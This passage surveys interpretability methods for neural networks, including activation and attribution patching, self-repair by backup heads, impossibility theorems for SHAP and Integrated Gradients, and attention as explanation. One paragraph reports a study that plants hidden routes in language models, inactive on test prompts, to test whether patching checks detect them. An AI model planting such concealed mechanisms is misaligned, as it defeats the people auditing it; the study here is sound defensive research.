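Heimersheim and Nanda show how restoring and corrupting can give different results, using an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the head doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, but only because its stored value already reflects the head's output. Corrupting either component stops the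 circuit from producing "Prize". In a chain like this, corrupting therefore finds every component, while restoring finds only the last. When two components are redundant, as in the earlier example, only restoring finds them.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the exact relation. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the component takes its value from run m and the other inputs to later layers come from run r. Then

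restoring effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

corrupting effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

The second minus the first is the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. The effect of removing an input feature differs from the effect of restoring it by the same quantity.

Much of the evidence on how large this gap gets comes from one task, indirect-object identification. The model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct three "name mover" heads, which copy "Mary" to the output. Two "negative" name movers make the right answer less likely.

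An auditor who relies on patching can get conflicting rankings of the same heads, depending on whether the ranking uses restoring or corrupting effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) had the largest restoring effect of any head, at 2.575, but the twelfth-largest corrupting effect, at 0.294. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word, 0.509 on the indirect-object task when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, and 0.15 on that same task in the larger GPT-2 medium.

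### How to corrupt the prompt

There are also several ways to produce the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embeddings, while others swap in a similar word, as in the Colosseum example. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. They restored the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' claim that factual recall happens in the model's early-middle layers. Token replacement produced hardly any peak. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

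Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. With noise, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the results with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks token replacement gave the sharper peak.

The two methods also picked out different heads in the indirect-object task. The table gives the number of heads from each known group whose effect on the probability of the right name was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

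| Group | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Neither column comes close to the full circuit. These runs corrupted only the second "John". When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every technique found all three name movers.

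Zhang and Nanda prefer token replacement because noise puts the network into states that did not occur in training. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John", whereas with token replacement the pattern stayed intact but with the two names swapped. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement (1.04 on the scale above) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

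### What to measure

Their argument for the logit difference is simpler. A probability can't fall below zero, and after token replacement the probability of "Mary" averaged 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The threshold for detection was −0.027, and negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so measuring probability missed it. The logit difference has no such floor, and using it revealed the head. It also cancels out the effect of any component that raises both names' logits equally.

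Noise and token replacement also gave more similar results when the metric was the logit difference. Each identified one name mover, three S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers. Some of the apparent disagreement between the corruption methods therefore came from the choice of metric.

Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but they describe a flaw in it. In the corrupted run, the wrong answer's logit is much higher than the right answer's, so a patch that merely damages the network will lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. They advise checking the two logits separately.

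### What researchers have found since

Later work complicates the advice to use similar prompts, which make patching more consistent partly by leaving fewer differences for it to detect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that when the indirect-object prompts only swapped the two names, restoring and corrupting gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.919. But all four "induction" heads, which help to detect the repeated name, fell outside the top 26 on the corrupting test, so the swap had hidden part of the circuit. With three unrelated names, one of these heads ranked second, probably because the swapped prompt still repeats a name and the unrelated names don't.

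Realistic prompts don't guarantee realistic activations either, because a patched run combines values from two different runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network outside its natural states. This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases the network could produce the right answer by a route it never normally uses.

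Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four language models and ensured that they were inactive on all the test prompts. They then looked for a way to detect patches that worked through these routes. Measuring the distance between the patched activation and natural ones helped little and was misleading on some tasks. A better check is to rerun the patch while holding later neurons within their natural ranges, and measure how much of its effect on the answer disappears.

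In unmodified models, no successful patch that copied a whole activation depended on out-of-range neurons in this way. For more elaborate interventions, at most 0.8% of successes did, apart from one kind that Liu and Chen deliberately barred from the main signal. These results support patching, but the check can miss successes that go through the wrong route. In the models with planted routes, it caught 80% to 94% of them when single neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unnatural. Methods that search for the best direction to patch are also riskier than copying. On a pronoun task, when a planted route drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of such a method's successes went mostly through that route.

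### When attribution patching contradicts patching

Attribution patching saves time by estimating all the effects from one gradient, but the estimates can be badly wrong. Zhang and Wang explain why with a Taylor expansion. Let M(a) be the output as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch makes. The true effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

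where ∇M is the gradient at a and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³ / 6, where L limits how fast H changes along the way. Zhang and Wang use the second term in two ways:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

corrected estimate = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The score compares the largest omitted term with the estimate. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

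Suppose M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 0, so δ = −1. The true effect is 0 − 1 = −1. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × (−1) = −2, twice the true effect. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1 and the corrected estimate is −1. The reliability score is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. The correction is exact here because the third derivative of a² is zero.

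With a sharper curve, the correction can increase the error. For M(a) = a⁵ and the same patch, the true effect is still −1. The gradient estimate is −5, and the correction adds ½ × 20 = 10, so the corrected estimate is +5. Zhang and Wang address this by dividing the patch into K smaller steps and correcting each one, which shrinks the bound on the error by a factor of K². With five steps, the estimate for a⁵ is −0.85.

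Both happened in real models. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Each cell lists this error for attribution patching, the one-step correction and the five-step correction, in that order. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a year with a later one.

| Model | Indirect object | Factual recall | Greater-than |
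|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1 → 12.0 → 3.0 | – | 44.1 → 33.8 → 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 → 47.5 → 18.0 | 68.7 → 65.6 → 64.4 | 35.7 → 25.6 → 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 → 5.7 → 2.9 | 41.6 → 35.8 → 32.1 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 → 9.1 → 6.6 | 51.7 → 43.2 → 40.7 | 7.4 → 0.6 → – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 → 8.4 → 3.5 | 53.2 → 50.5 → 48.7 | 19.5 → 7.8 → 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 60.8 → 57.0 → 56.9 | – |

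The errors don't shrink as models grow. On factual recall, even five steps leave errors of 32% to 64%, so the correction can't replace exact patches there.

Most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of the whole network and the curvature of the component's own activation function. Correcting with the component's curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

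The reliability score is most useful for deciding which estimates to check. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had estimates that far off. In GPT-2, the score flagged the estimate for head 4.11, which is part of the known indirect-object circuit. Exact patching ranked this head 7th, while attribution patching ranked it 27th and estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true value. The correction raised it to 12th.

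Averaging over many prompts doesn't reliably remove these errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's errors tend to have the same sign from prompt to prompt, so they can be corrected. They measured some components exactly on a few prompts and used the average error to correct estimates on new prompts. This cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%.

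In some models, attribution patching estimates the effects of exact patching poorly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in two robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π₀.₅. When the researchers reversed directions such as "left" and "right" in the instructions, attribution patching gave effects close to zero or slightly positive for several layers of π₀.₅, while exact patching gave strongly negative ones.

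McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained five tiny transformers to track nested brackets. The correlations between the gradient estimates and the measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three of the five models the estimates tended to rank components backwards. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation was 0.05. Integrated Gradients, applied to one component at a time, reached 0.98. That result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks because, as McCann acknowledges, completeness guarantees that the method's score equals the measured effect if it uses enough steps.

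McCann's explanation is that gradients become small and noisy once training has converged. This makes sense for the bracket models, whose loss is nearly flat around each correct answer because they make almost no mistakes. It is less convincing for Pythia-70m, whose loss on ordinary text is far from zero. Both experiments measured changes in the loss. The logit difference might give better estimates because it doesn't level off as the model becomes more confident.

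### Backup components

Exact patches can mislead too, even with good prompts and a good metric. In the toy network at (1, 1), a = 1 and b = 0. If a patch sets a to 0, the network recomputes b = min(1, 1 − 0) = 1, and the output is still 1. Setting b to 0 changes nothing because it is already 0. Corrupting one component at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, although a supplied the whole output. If b is held at 0 while a is set to 0, the output falls to 0.

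GPT-2 small behaves in a similar way. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers at once, and the model's margin in favour of the right name fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads, known as backup name movers, made up for the loss. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Researchers call this self-repair and measure it as the gap between a component's direct effect on the output and the effect of removing it. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head adds 0.5 directly to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a typical repair of about 70% and argue that the remaining 30% of the effect is usually enough to notice. Removing the name movers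 as a group, however, lowered the margin by only about 11%.

A backup is even harder to find than the component it replaces. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as a component that does nothing. Their method removes the main heads first, then removes each remaining head in turn and ranks these heads by how much larger the effect of removing them is than in the intact model. In the toy network, the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 1 once a is gone. In GPT-2, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the analyst must already know the main heads. When the method started by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, no better than chance.

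It isn't clear that backups switch on. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removal of the name movers to the two negative heads. These heads normally suppress a name that the model is about to predict, so they suppress less when the name movers are gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) extends this idea to self-repair in general. Suppose one head adds 3 to the right answer's score and a second head always subtracts half of what the first adds. Removing the first head lowers the score by 1.5 instead of 3, though no backup has switched on.

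To tell the two accounts apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of the upstream signal instead of deleting it, from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). A backup that switches on should contribute little until the signal drops below some level. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line,

E(λ) = own contribution + γλ

with a negative γ. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 units had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights.

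Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results suggest that the known backups do not all behave the same way. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were gone, and one changed from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Either way, if corrupting a component has little effect, that supports the claim that the answer would have survived without the component, but not the claim that the component contributed nothing.

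### Why use patching as the reference anyway

There is still a good case for letting patching settle one kind of dispute. When attribution patching and exact patching give different results for the same swap, prompt and metric, the attribution patching result is wrong, because attribution patching only estimates what exact patching measures. No comparable measurement can settle a disagreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, because they divide up the output by different conventions.

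When exact patching experiments conflict, each result is still true of the swap that produced it, and further runs can often explain the conflict. The gap between the effects of restoring a component and corrupting it is an interaction, and four runs are enough to calculate it. Patching several components together can reveal backup components.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, use joint patches to test whether a head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes, as most circuit diagrams assume. Patching one head at a time generally can't test this, because patching the earlier head makes the later one recompute, and patching the later head leaves the earlier one at its clean value. The joint patches change the earlier head while holding the later one fixed, first at its clean output and then at a replacement. When they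 ran this test on an S-inhibition head and a name mover, the name mover's effect shifted by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size across runs, and the result held up on 24 new prompts. Kadu and colleagues still call it exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

An auditor would also have to run the patches on the prediction in question, because published circuit maps mostly show averages over many inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that a component's importance varies from input to input even with exact patching, so an attention head that matters on average may have done little for that prediction. Whether several different circuits could pass the same patching tests is a separate problem.

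Patching doesn't directly settle the dispute over "eastwood", because the four methods scored an input token, while patching scores components, whose states also contain information from other words. The cleanest patch would replace the token's embedding with another name's before the first layer. But that is the same as editing the sentence and rerunning the model, which an auditor can do without access to the network's internals.

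## The view that auditors should query the model instead

Replacing "eastwood" with another name in the review and rerunning the model would show whether the label changes, which none of the four conflicting scores shows. Some researchers think that whenever explanations conflict, auditors should decide what they need to know about the model's behaviour and test that directly, rather than choose between the explanations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) supports this view with a proof that, for some common questions, scores from Integrated Gradients and SHAP can be no better than a guess.

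### Three models with the same score

A complete method's scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Such a method can give a feature a score of 0 even when small changes to that feature change the output. For example, let f(x) = x(1 − x) be a model with one feature, with input 1 and baseline 0. The output is 0 at both points, so the feature must get a score of 0. But the slope of f is 1 − 2x, which is −1 at x = 1, so raising x slightly lowers the output by about the same amount.

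At least two other models get the same score:

| Model | Output at 1 | Output at 0 | Score from any complete method | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(1 − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

The score doesn't tell an applicant whether to raise or lower x, but a single run at 1.1 distinguishes the three models. A positive score wouldn't help either. If someone changed the first model to output −5 near 0 but left it unchanged near 1, the score would rise to 5, but raising x from 1 would still lower the output.

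### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, for example H₀, that small changes to a feature don't affect the output, and H₁, that they do. The test chooses between them using the attribution scores, and it may choose partly at random. Two numbers describe how well it does in the worst case:

sensitivity = lowest probability of choosing H₁, over all models for which H₁ is true

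specificity = lowest probability of choosing H₀, over all models for which H₀ is true

A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and chooses H₁ with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), then feature i gets the score that gᵢ would get on its own. The theorem also needs two assumptions. The hypotheses must concern the model's behaviour near the input, with at least part of the baseline outside that neighbourhood. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to include suitable piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Then every test satisfies

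specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so in the worst case no test based on the scores beats guessing. The proof works much like the example:

1. Take one model for which H₀ is true and one for which H₁ is true, each a sum of single-feature functions.
2. By completeness and linearity, the score of feature i in each model is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the baseline.
3. Change the functions far from the input until both models have the same scores. Nothing changes near the input, so each hypothesis remains true of its model.
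4. The test now receives identical scores for both models, so it chooses H₁ with the same probability q for each. Its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two tasks. In finding spurious features, the user asks whether the output changes at all when the feature varies near the input. In recourse, or advising rejected applicants what to change, the user asks whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the output. A large SHAP score for income therefore doesn't guarantee that a higher income would help, and a score of zero for a suspect feature doesn't rule out that the model uses it.

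The theorem guarantees only that a rich class of models contains some with the same scores and opposite behaviour. It doesn't imply that SHAP is misleading for every model. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient or the removal of single features, because neither is complete.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey cite it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients do.

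Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that, in general, no attribution method can be both robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar scores, and recourse sensitive, meaning that the scores point towards a change that would help. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose x is at most 0 or at least 2, and applicants can change x by at most 1. For a rejected applicant with x below 1, only lowering x helps, so the score must be negative. Above 1, only raising x helps, so the score must be positive. A score that changes smoothly must therefore be 0 at x = 1, where it indicates no direction even though the applicant could get approved by moving either way.

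### Running the model many times

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the two tasks, using models trained on eight datasets. Both methods often did little better than guessing, so they can fail on trained models as well as on functions invented for a proof.

On this view, an auditor should define the task precisely and then evaluate the model repeatedly, instead of relying on explanation methods. For a question about behaviour near one input, the auditor would decide which changes to the input matter, draw random inputs from that range, run the model on each, and use the outputs to choose between hypotheses about the model's behaviour. The number of evaluations needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

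A simple calculation shows where the cost comes from. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of the range, the chance that m random runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ᵐ

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of random inputs, an auditor who runs the model on 300 of them has a 5% chance of missing it, however many features the model has. The number of features matters when the behaviour depends on many of them at once. Suppose it appears only when every feature is in the upper half of its range. With ten features, it occurs in 1 of every 1,024 random inputs, and the auditor needs about 3,100 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With twenty features, it occurs in about one in a million, and the auditor needs about 3.1 million runs.

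Querying one feature at a time takes far fewer queries, but like the single-removal test it misses redundant words such as "superb" and "brilliant". An auditor who also deletes pairs of words will find them, and a 20-word review has only 190 pairs. But the same review has over a million possible sets of words, so testing every set soon becomes impractical for longer texts.

### What an explanation rules out

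One response to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls that requirement overly restrictive, keeps only linearity, and builds a model's scores from the scores of very simple functions. But incomplete methods, such as the gradient, can also fail to reveal how a model behaves. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) always stays within 0.001 of x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, so the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the output at another.

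*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general criterion for tabular data. The user starts with a class of models that might include the true model. Learning the prediction rules out every model that would have predicted something else, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if there is a nonzero probability that, on a random sample of other inputs, the models left after the explanation can produce fewer patterns of outputs than those left after the prediction alone.

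This is a weak requirement, but common methods don't meet it unless the user already knows that the model is simple or robust. In the table below, an anchor consists of a rule that covers the input, such as "income above 40,000 and no bankruptcy", and the rule's precision, which is the share of covered cases that get the same label as the input. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different label.

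| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the user knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are bounded and change no faster than a known rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor | a tree of any depth, with precision between 0% and 100% | the tree's depth is limited, or the precision is 100% |
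| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or no closer input gets a different label |

The result for SHAP is the least obvious, since SHAP uses outputs from a large part of the input space. But the scores at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can keep these fixed and still give any outputs on a finite sample of other cases. Günther and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, any finite number of these explanations remains uninformative.

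Their result also limits what queries can show. An ordinary counterfactual is one run of the model that returned a different label, and without further assumptions it shows nothing certain about nearby inputs. Random sampling avoids this problem by giving a probability instead of a certainty. The 5% figure above holds however complicated the model is. Günther and colleagues' framework counts only models that the user can rule out with certainty, and they leave probable conclusions for future work.

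### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The impossibility result of Caraker and colleagues concerns a different kind of disagreement. Suppose a lender's data contain income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. The lender trains two equally good models that differ only in their random seed. One may rely more on income and the other more on the ratio. Caraker and colleagues ask for a ranking of features that is faithful to each model's scores, stable across models, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts one feature of every pair ahead of the other, not that the scores add up.

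No ranking can have all three properties. A ranking that puts income on top is unfaithful to the second model, and one that puts the ratio on top is unfaithful to the first. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie between interchangeable features.

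That average suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter to models of this type. An auditor usually has one deployed model, and a ranking can be both faithful to that model and complete. The theorem therefore can't explain why LIME and SHAP disagree about one of that model's decisions. It does affect how long an audit remains valid, because a finding that the lender's model relies mainly on income may no longer hold after the next retraining.

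### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by not deploying black box models where the stakes are high. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations match the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% to distrust.

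An explanation can also match a model's predictions but use features the model doesn't. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a criminal risk score, with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME that build an imitation of the model. It doesn't apply to a removal score, which is the difference between the model's outputs on two runs.

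Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

1. The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
2. The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The defendant has more than three prior offences.

On the Broward County data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns.

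Attribution methods would still disagree about this list, for example when a 19-year-old man with five prior offences is compared with a 30-year-old man who has none. Changing only the younger man's age leaves the prediction at "arrest" because the third rule still applies, and changing only his record leaves it there because the first rule does. Removal therefore gives both features a score of 0, the Shapley value gives each 0.5, and restoring either one gives 1, as with the two words of praise. But nobody needs to settle that conflict, because anyone who reads the list can see that he meets two conditions, either of which is enough.

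Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that too broad a rule could discourage companies from taking part. Her proposals also come too late for people already assessed with a black box. An auditor could show that a three-rule model would have been as accurate, but this wouldn't explain what the deployed model did.

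The case is harder to make for text, where the inputs are words instead of a few meaningful columns. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) nevertheless extends Rudin's approach to language models. It argues that attributions computed after ordinary training may be right but aren't guaranteed to be, because the training never tied the model's predictions to variables people can interpret.

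### How much the theorems show about trained models

A common reply is that the theorems describe worst cases, and trained models may be better behaved. You et al. find Bilodeau et al.'s result unsurprising because they take it to mean that a linear explanation can't capture a highly non-linear model. But x(1 − x) is a simple function, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also constructs a two-feature regression model with misleading SHAP scores.

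Simple counterexamples still don't show how often training produces such models. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) leaves the same question open for its counterexamples to feature visualisation, which generates images to show what a unit in a network responds to. An answer would require a much better theory of what training produces. For attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on this point than their theorem, but they cover only certain tasks and datasets. The experiments give an auditor good reason not to rely on an untested SHAP score for recourse, but they don't show that the score is wrong for any particular applicant.

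### Knowing what to ask

A more serious limitation of querying is that the auditor has to think of the question. The engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' example didn't know that the arthritis network relied on a hospital tag, so would have had no reason to remove the tag from the X-rays and rerun the network. Even Rudin grants explanations some value here. She describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine, and writes that even an explanation of the black box would have revealed this.

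This suggests using explanations to propose hypotheses, then querying the model to test them. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) recommends a similar approach to business researchers, who often treat SHAP scores as evidence about the world. Günther and colleagues also accept explanations as a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm.

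People seem to test their ideas when they can. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants first saw only attributions for a network's internal components, and all reasoned from correlations. Once they could also strengthen or weaken the components, all eight ran at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis beforehand. Because the first phase gave them no way to run a test, the change shows that they used the new tool but doesn't show whether the attributions had given them good hypotheses.

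Explanations may also add little to what an informed person would guess without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of chat models with counterfactual experiments, took cases in which interpretability tools had suggested why a model behaved oddly. It gave language models only a description of the behaviour and asked for their five best hypotheses. For every combination of model and behaviour, the tools' hypothesis was among the first three at least 60% of the time.

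But in those cases somebody had already noticed the odd behaviour. The hospital tag caused no obviously odd behaviour to describe, because the network's answers on tagged X-rays looked like ordinary diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues' maps did highlight the tag, but they highlighted it almost as much for networks that ignored it, so they were nearly useless as evidence that a network relied on it. They could still have suggested the tag as something to test, which would have been easy to do by adding it to other X-rays and rerunning the network.

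## Whether deletion scores can pick the better explanation

Most real models have no planted shortcut to check an explanation against, so researchers often remove the features it ranks highest and rerun the model. They assume that the output will fall quickly if the explanation is faithful. Rieger and Hansen tested their averaged explanations this way, and so did Xu and colleagues. Much of the evidence for one method over another therefore depends on whether the test works.

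### How deletion and insertion scores work

To compute a deletion score, a program does the following:

1. Sort the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Remove them in that order, a few at a time, for example by blackening pixels or deleting words.
3. After each step, run the model and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Average these probabilities.

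A low score is good, because it means that the output fell early. An insertion score starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order, so a high score is good. Some researchers remove the lowest-ranked features first instead, in which case a good explanation keeps the output high for longer. For text, researchers often report the same curves under other names:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − deletion score

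sufficiency = f(x) − insertion score

Suppose a review has three words, "superb", "brilliant" and "film", and "film" has no effect on the output. One explanation ranks the words in that order, and a worse one ranks "film" above "brilliant". The table gives both scores for the two toy models, one where either word of praise is enough and one that needs both.

| Ranking | Either is enough: deletion | Either is enough: insertion | Both are needed: deletion | Both are needed: insertion |
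|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, brilliant, film | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| superb, film, brilliant | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Deletion exposes the mistake only in the model where either word is enough, and insertion exposes it only in the model that needs both. Neither score uses the size of the attributions, so an explanation that gives each word of praise 0.5 will always tie with one that gives each word 1. These scores therefore can't settle that kind of disagreement.

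### Does attention explain a prediction?

Attention is a useful test case because researchers have argued since 2019 about whether it explains predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace gave two reasons to doubt that it does. Attention weights in text classifiers agreed poorly with gradients and with the effects of removing single words, although those two measures agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace also took trained networks and changed only the attention weights, one text at a time. They easily found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction, and concluded that the original weights couldn't faithfully explain it.

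Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and removals convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that someone invents for one text don't belong to any trained model. A typical film review in their data had 179 tokens, which the network combines into a single number that many other weightings could also produce. They also held that attention offers *an* explanation and doesn't have to be the only one.

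Their own experiments used LSTMs with an attention layer:

- They fixed all the attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01. Attention can't explain much there, since the network hardly needs it. When the task was to predict from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient had a diabetes diagnosis, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
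- They trained a simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and combined its outputs using attention weights from elsewhere. On film reviews its F1 was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights.
- They trained a second LSTM to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews it was as accurate as the original (0.906 against 0.902), although its attention differed substantially. When they gave its weights to the simpler network, F1 fell to 0.700.

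Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that a second LSTM like this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. But it is a different model and can reach the same answers in a different way, so its attention doesn't show that the original's was wrong. The simpler network's success is also limited evidence for attention, because it shows that the LSTM attends to words that help to predict the label, but not that those words decided any particular prediction.

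The question is still open, according to the review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026). *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relies on Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument to justify using attention to sentences to explain legal predictions, and checks the result by removing the sentences with the highest weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports an objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to score the input already exist.

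### Testing attention rollout

Attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, was meant to fix one fault of raw attention. On Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, rollout matched the effects of removing single words much better than raw attention in the last layer did. The gap was smaller for gradients, with correlations of 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for last-layer attention. But raw attention in the first layer did about as well as rollout, with correlations of 0.69 against 0.71 for word removals and 0.53 against 0.54 for gradients.

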